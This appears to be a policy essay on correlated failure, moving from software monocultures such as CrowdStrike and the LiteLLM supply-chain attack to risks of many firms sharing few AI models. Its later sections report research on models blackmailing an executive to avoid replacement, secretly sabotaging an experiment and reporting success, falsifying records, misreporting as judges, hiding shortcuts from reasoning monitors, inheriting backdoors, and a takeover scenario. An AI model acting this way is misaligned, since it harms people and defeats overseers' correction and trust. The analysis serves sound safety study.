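In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had hit 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Repairs took much longer. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the fix as starting a machine in safe mode and deleting a file, which staff often had to do by hand, one machine at a time. Airlines stopped flights, hospitals lost the use of some of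 their systems, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported effects continuing into the following week. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The update did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes.

The concentration index H would have given almost no warning of this. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, and a product with a 1% share adds only 0.0001 to H. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services. An index that covered only those services would have been more useful.

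Several outages in late 2025 began in shared cloud services. On 20 October, a fault in the address records of an Amazon database service in Virginia disrupted many websites and apps for most of a day. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft's Azure cloud caused an outage of about eight hours. On 18 November, an oversized configuration file brought down much of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. ChatGPT and Claude both relied on Cloudflare to connect with users, so many people could reach neither for several hours, and keeping one as a backup for the other didn't help.

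### One gateway to many models

Firms that worry about losing an AI provider often connect to several through one piece of software. LiteLLM, a free library, accepts requests in one format and passes each to the provider whose model the user has chosen. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, and it ran one that attackers had compromised. Trivy ran in the environment that held the credentials for publishing new releases. The attackers stole those credentials and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software.

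The malware searched each machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because the first complaint took an hour and 19 minutes to arrive. Also, 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700.

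Some victims had not installed LiteLLM themselves. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, describes its own case in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). It used LiteLLM to reach models from many providers, but a plugin in an engineer's code editor automatically installed the bad version. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the engineer investigated. Without that bug, the attack might have lasted much longer.

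Most LiteLLM users who escaped did so because they had an older copy. PyPI estimates that 50% to 60% of installations are set to use a specific version instead of the latest one. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run package of the software, was also set to a specific version, so its users were safe.

The AI models kept working throughout, but a machine that used five providers might hold the keys to all five, and the thieves could take them all at once. A gateway can also cause a joint loss of service. If a firm uses two providers that are each down on 1% of days, independently of each other, both are down on 0.01% of days. If the firm reaches them through a gateway that is itself down on 0.1% of days, it loses both on about 0.11% of days, or 11 times as often. That is still much better than relying on one provider, so the gateway makes sense for the firm. But if thousands of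 firms use the same gateway, they all lose service when it goes down, whichever models they picked.

A ban or suspension gives firms a reason to install a gateway so that they can switch models quickly next time. If many firms install the same gateway, a fault in it could disrupt all of them at once.

### The case for one well-guarded product

In *Monoculture* (2003), a debate with Geer in an engineering magazine, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued that companies standardise because variety makes systems more expensive to buy, run and maintain. An airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect that grounds one type.

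This is a good argument against variety within each company, but two airlines can standardise on different aircraft. Each then keeps most of the savings, and a defect in one type of aircraft grounds only one airline. Each hospital in a region could likewise use just one AI model, as long as the hospitals did not all choose the same one. Stamp's *Risks of Monoculture* (2004) explains why buyers are unlikely to end up with this variety on their own. Support is easy to find for popular products, so each buyer has a reason to choose what others have chosen, even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

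Whether variety helps also depends on the kind of attack. Uniformity helps against bad settings but makes software flaws more damaging. Birman and Schneider's Air Force workshop report also describes attacks that exploit trust between machines. Computers inside an organisation's network usually trust each other, so an attacker who gets into one can often reach the rest. If the computers run different software, the attacker has more flaws to choose from when breaking into the first one.

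In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider argue for deploying a monoculture together with automated diversity. Every copy of a program does the same thing, but a tool randomly changes hidden details, such as where the program keeps things in memory. An attack that relies on something being in a particular place then usually fails. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include a defence of this kind, which gave Geer a sense of "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Some attacks still get through, however, and those that fail often crash the program, which is a problem if it has to keep running.

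Defenders of uniformity also point out that a popular product has more people looking after it and that one patch can protect everyone. The response to the Log4j flaw partly supports this argument. Companies, governments and volunteers worked through the December holidays to contain the flaw, which may help explain why there were fewer attacks than predicted. LiteLLM's popularity probably helped in its case too, since PyPI received 13 reports about it within a few hours.

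Slammer is evidence on the other side, because Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw about six months before the worm appeared. Geer and colleagues write that so many patches go uninstalled because ordinary users often don't know how to install them and operators of critical systems fear that a patch will break something. Microsoft released 39 mandatory patches in the first eight and a half months of 2003, more than most users could keep up with.

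The incidents also disagree about how quickly people should update:

| Incident | Would a different product have helped? | Would later updating have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Yes against infection, but not always against a lost connection | No, the update contained the remedy |
| Log4Shell | Only a product without the same library | No, the update contained the remedy |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes, because the update was the fault |
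| Cloud outages of 2025 | Only a product that did not rely on the same cloud | No |
| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes, because the update contained the malware |

PyPI suggests that programmers set their tools to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, except for security fixes. This gives researchers time to find malware before most people install it. Suppliers can get a similar benefit by sending each update to a small group of customers first. Either method keeps more than one version in use for a while, so even users of the same product don't all receive a bad update at once.

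### What carries over to AI models

The provider of a hosted AI model can change it for every customer at once, as CrowdStrike could with its software. But the model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can fix a bad change without anyone repairing customers' machines. This makes recovery much faster than the days of manual repairs that followed CrowdStrike's update. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for more than four hours after the company installed new monitoring software across its systems. The software overloaded the tools that manage OpenAI's servers, which engineers needed in order to remove it. Service came back for everyone once the engineers had regained control.

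Open-weight models are more like Log4j, because nobody has a complete list of who runs old copies or which products contain them, so flawed copies could stay in use for years.

Flaws in a model are also harder to fix than the one in Log4j, whose developers could change the lines of code responsible. A model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, and usually nobody can identify the ones that cause a particular mistake. The provider can train the model further or add a filter, but it has to check whether the mistake still occurs in other forms and whether other answers have become worse. It can also go back to an earlier model if that one doesn't have the same flaw. The patching argument is weaker for AI because providers may not have a correction that works, even though they could deliver one to everyone within hours.

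Automated diversity doesn't carry over easily to AI models either. Rearranging a program in memory doesn't change its answers, so a model protected this way would still fail on the same misleading text. Training several versions of a model would change some answers, but it costs far more.

The workshop's point about trust does apply to AI agents. Suppose a firm runs three agents on three different models, and all can read the same confidential files. If each model independently follows 5% of malicious instructions, and an attacker tries each instruction on all three agents, about 14% will work on at least one, which is enough to leak the files. If all three agents used the same model and always reacted alike, only 5% would work. Using several models can therefore make a single firm easier to attack, although differences between firms prevent one trick from working on all of them.

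### Whether policy created these monocultures

No government order created the dependence behind any of these incidents. Companies chose SQL Server, CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud, and programmers adopted Log4j because it was free and easy to use. Geer and colleagues blamed Microsoft's lock-in for the dominance of Windows, while Stamp also mentioned the advantage of reaching the market first. The incidents are therefore evidence of what happens once many people share a product, but they provide little evidence on whether policy shocks lead to sharing.

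The Air Force was not the only part of the US government to standardise its computers deliberately. In a 2007 post titled *Diversity*, CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, criticised a common-desktop programme run by the White House budget office and the Defense Department. The centre thought the programme would make computers easier to maintain day to day but probably more vulnerable to new attacks. Four years earlier, Geer and colleagues had asked the government to set an example by not standardising.

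Policies meant to improve security can accidentally reduce software variety. Geer and colleagues wanted to make companies liable when security flaws harm users, but Stamp warned that liability, like the cost of complying with regulations, might favour the richest suppliers.

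## When the shared flaw is misalignment

CrowdStrike's faulty update would have crashed a test machine, but a misaligned model can pass its tests and misbehave only after people have come to rely on it. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in an invented scenario in which it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, and told it to consider first whether it was in a test. *Agentic Misalignment* reports that the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour. But if the pattern holds outside the laboratory, tests will understate the danger to every customer.

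Copies of a misaligned model may also start to misbehave at the same time. Ordinary errors are spread out over time because customers bring different cases, but misbehaviour can depend on a condition that every copy meets at once, such as news of a war or an announcement that the provider will retire the model. In that case, a year of good behaviour at a thousand firms is weak evidence of safety, because none of the copies has met the condition yet.

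Finally, a misaligned model may interfere with attempts to correct it or other models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment that would alter another model's internal workings. It secretly replaced the data that controlled the alteration with zeros, so the training run changed nothing, and then reported success. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation. If the experiment had been meant to repair a fault, the team would have believed the fault was gone.

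### Christiano's correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known account of misaligned systems failing together. In this account, training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because good performance earns it more responsibility. Developers can't easily remove such systems by choosing the ones that seem trustworthy, since that only rewards seeming trustworthy.

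Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worries because many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But developers improve models in small steps, so they might arrive at a model that does roughly what they want before any model is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

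As long as people can recover from a failure, influence-seeking systems do best by being useful and looking harmless. Some will fail early, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. These incidents are warnings, but if people deal well with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify expensive reforms. As society hands more work to machines, it may eventually become unable to recover if many automated systems fail together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation.

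Christiano expects the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other crisis. A few AI systems would misbehave in response, creating stranger conditions in which others also fail, and frightened people would make things worse. Recovery would be harder than after an ordinary accident because the influence-seeking systems would still be there and might be too sophisticated to remove. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. People who wanted to reverse the decision would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying.

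In Christiano's scenario, AI systems from different companies could turn against humans at the same time even if they don't share a base model, because the same crisis changes what each of them stands to gain. If so, neither losing models to a policy shock nor adding providers would change the danger much.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that leading models cost so much to develop that a few of them will probably power most AI agents. Agents that depend on the same model share its failure modes, biases and security holes. A ban that moves agents onto fewer base models therefore increases the risk that many of them fail in the same way. Neither account includes an estimate of how likely such a failure is.

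### When one flawed model is enough

Suppose that each of five models has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw that tests don't reveal. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is flawed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the probability that all five are flawed is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If everyone uses a single model, both probabilities are 10%.

The effect of diversity therefore depends on how many flawed models it takes to cause a catastrophe:

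| Flawed models needed | Chance with five independent models | Chance with one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

Using five models instead of one quadruples the danger if one flawed model is enough to cause harm, makes little difference if two are needed, and cuts the danger to less than a tenth if three are needed.

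Even a small shared cause removes most of the protection that comes from using several models. Suppose all five developers use a training method that has a 1% chance of producing the flaw in every model, and each model's total risk is still 10%. The chance that all five are flawed rises about a thousandfold, from 0.001% to about 1%. The chance that at least one is flawed falls only slightly, from 41% to 39%. If the cause is fully shared, the models are either all flawed or all sound, so five models carry the same risk as one.

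**Misuse or escape.** A single flawed model can cause a disaster, so each additional model adds another chance of one. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers doesn't need other models to do the same.

A ban reduces this danger only if it keeps the model away from everyone who might misuse it and prevents it from escaping. The recent orders did not achieve this. Claude stayed on sale to the public, and DeepSeek's weights stayed available for download. Anthropic also found that other models could perform the exploit task that prompted the June suspension. A ban of this kind can leave the users it covers with fewer models to choose from without making misuse any harder.

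When hospitals or payment systems can cover for one another, a catastrophe requires most of them to fail, so using a more diverse set of models lowers the risk. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, a ban that cuts the number of models from five to three raises the chance that a majority are flawed from 0.86% to 2.8%.

If one model does the work and another inspects it, harm requires both to be flawed. If each model has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1% when they are independent and 10% when the same model does both jobs.

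Christiano's scenario combines these cases. A few flawed systems are enough to start the crisis, but it becomes unrecoverable only if many others fail too. More diversity among systems would make the crisis more likely to start but, unless their failures share a cause, less likely to spread.

### Hidden traits that pass between related models

Models built on the same base can inherit its faults and also pick up traits from one another through data that looks harmless.

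Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference carried over when the two had the same base model, but not when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that more worrying traits can spread this way. One was a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher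 to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board position. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before training. Students of teachers not steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7%.

A developer could therefore remove every suspicious sentence from its training data and still pass on misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. But the transfer was always incomplete and often required unusual access. The chess student and the main backdoor student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. Another student learned a backdoor from just the numbers, but needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

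*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable part to a model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was weak when this part was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also usually required the same background instructions in training and in use. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training and 13% without them.

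Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, partly disagree. They found the effect in a small model even when they trained all its parameters, and found that a common base helps a great deal but isn't essential. When the teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison model in 97% of runs, with a median increase in those runs of 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. All the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

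Harmful behaviour may spread differently from animal preferences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers models misaligned through medical and financial training data. Misalignment spread most when a model from the teacher's family wrote the training data, but it still spread substantially when other models wrote it.

Shared lineage is thus a good reason to treat two models as nearly one when estimating the risk of hidden misalignment, although the evidence doesn't show exactly how similar they are. If several suppliers lose a model and quickly train substitutes on the output of the same surviving model, the substitutes could acquire its hidden traits, especially if they share its base model.

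### Whether companies' models misbehave alike

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each played an AI agent that managed a company's emails. In the main version, the agent was instructed to serve American interests, then learned that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day. It also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

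Models from different companies can therefore misbehave at the same time because they react to the same situation. Suppose all five models faced this situation on one day in a hundred, and reacted independently once they were in it. All five would blackmail someone on about one day in 220. If each model misbehaved just as often but on unrelated days, all five would do so on the same day only about once in 20 billion days.

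However, the models didn't all react to the same triggers. When the company planned to replace the agent but had no conflict with its goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. Anthropic also wrote the scenario to close off harmless options, and repeatedly adjusted it to provoke two of its own models. At the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

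Newer models from different companies have less in common. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study of 22 models from nine developers, repeated the blackmail test and ran two others on some of the models. In one, a model could leak confidential documents, and in the other, it could let a trapped executive die by cancelling an emergency call.

| Model | Blackmail | Leak | Cancelled emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
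| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that the choice of provider now matters more than the number of providers. A ban that moved users from Claude to DeepSeek would increase this risk even if the effective number of models rose.

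However, the low scores may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the blackmail scenario as a test. Lynch and colleagues mention that when researchers suppressed an earlier Claude model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, so Anthropic's models seem to have improved.

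Customers' instructions also affect how far copies of one model misbehave together. In the 2026 tests, adding a safety instruction reduced blackmail by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 95% to 10%, so two firms using that model with different instructions could see very different behaviour. But the same kind of instruction reduced blackmail by Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 99% to 85%, and made no real difference to an older DeepSeek model. The objection that misbehaviour depends on each customer's setup therefore holds only for some models.

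Lynch and colleagues studied less familiar scenarios, with 20 runs for each model. In the simulated laboratory, models from all six developers sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they nearly always told the team. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly, apart from one run in which Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly made an unauthorised backup.

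In another scenario, the founder of a company asked an agent to help cover up a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model in the same series as Gemini 3.5 Flash, altered them in 13. A newer version can differ from its predecessor as much as from a competitor's model. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they developed the scenarios using only some of the models.

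Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

### When the checker shares the motive

Companies increasingly use AI models to judge other models' behaviour, and the verdicts can determine how developers train later models. Lynch and colleagues tested whether these judges are honest when they object to the consequences. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order to help with either experiments meant to distress AI models or political surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had obeyed its operator. The correct answer was always no, but the judges learned that developers would use this answer to train the refusals away.

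Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62 to 86% of cases (78% on average). Models from four other companies did so in 1 to 14% (10% on average). The stated consequences influenced the Claude models. When the researchers reversed them, so that "obeyed" was the answer that would train the refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

Many people would agree with these refusals, but a judge that misreports behaviour it approves of would be just as unreliable if the behaviour were harmful. On these transcripts, a judge from another company would have given about an eighth as many wrong verdicts. That probably overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers chose subjects on which Claude models have strong tendencies. Other companies' models might misreport different behaviour.

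An organisation with only one approved provider can't get this benefit. Even if it has several, its checkers may not be independent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of judging for themselves. They treat this conformity as a separate problem from agents sharing similar underlying models, so adding a second provider doesn't necessarily solve it.

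### A defect from one company's training

Some misalignment comes from a mistake at a single developer. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for earning a high score without doing the task properly was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

The penalty led the model to mention shortcuts less often while it continued to take them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without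 access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any product. The same mistake in a commercial model would have made misbehaviour harder for all of that model's users to notice, but would not have affected other companies' customers. Reducing five providers to three would expose more people to each such mistake. Other developers could make the same mistake independently, but doing so at the same time would be a coincidence.

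One defect of this sort reached the public in 2025. OpenAI had changed how it rewarded GPT-4o during training, partly by using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had not tested specifically for this problem before release. A defect that users enjoy less could come to light sooner, while one that the model hides better could go uncorrected for longer. If a defect had both traits, the outcome would depend on which effect was stronger.

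### Few developers or many

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives one of the main safety arguments for having few AI developers. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill for winning. OpenAI expressed a similar fear in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead.

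This argument applies to the national models that governments may fund after a policy shock. If two more independent developers join the five in the earlier example, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises from 41% to 52%, even if the competition doesn't make anyone less careful.

A small number of developers may also be easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about auditing a single hiring algorithm for discrimination, and it plausibly extends to AI developers, since a limited number of inspectors could spend more time on each. However, better inspection would have to reduce risk a great deal if a catastrophe requires several models to fail. In the five-model example, if it requires three flawed models, inspectors would have to cut a single model's risk from 10% to below 0.86% to make it safer than five independent ones. Inspection is also least reliable for flaws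 that models hide during tests.

Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, see the small number of underlying models as a source of danger. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) argues that governments should buy from several AI developers and also use smaller, specialised models. The precedent is a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component. prue acknowledges that leading models have similar designs and training data, so several suppliers may still share a flaw. Likewise, a second factory could maintain supply after a fire at the first, but it would repeat any mistake in the design they shared.

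Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to withdraw a dangerous model. The June suspension did limited damage because users had alternatives. If earlier exclusions had left a health service with only one approved model, and officials then discovered that the model was deceiving doctors, they would have to either stop the services that depend on it or keep using a model they knew was unsafe.
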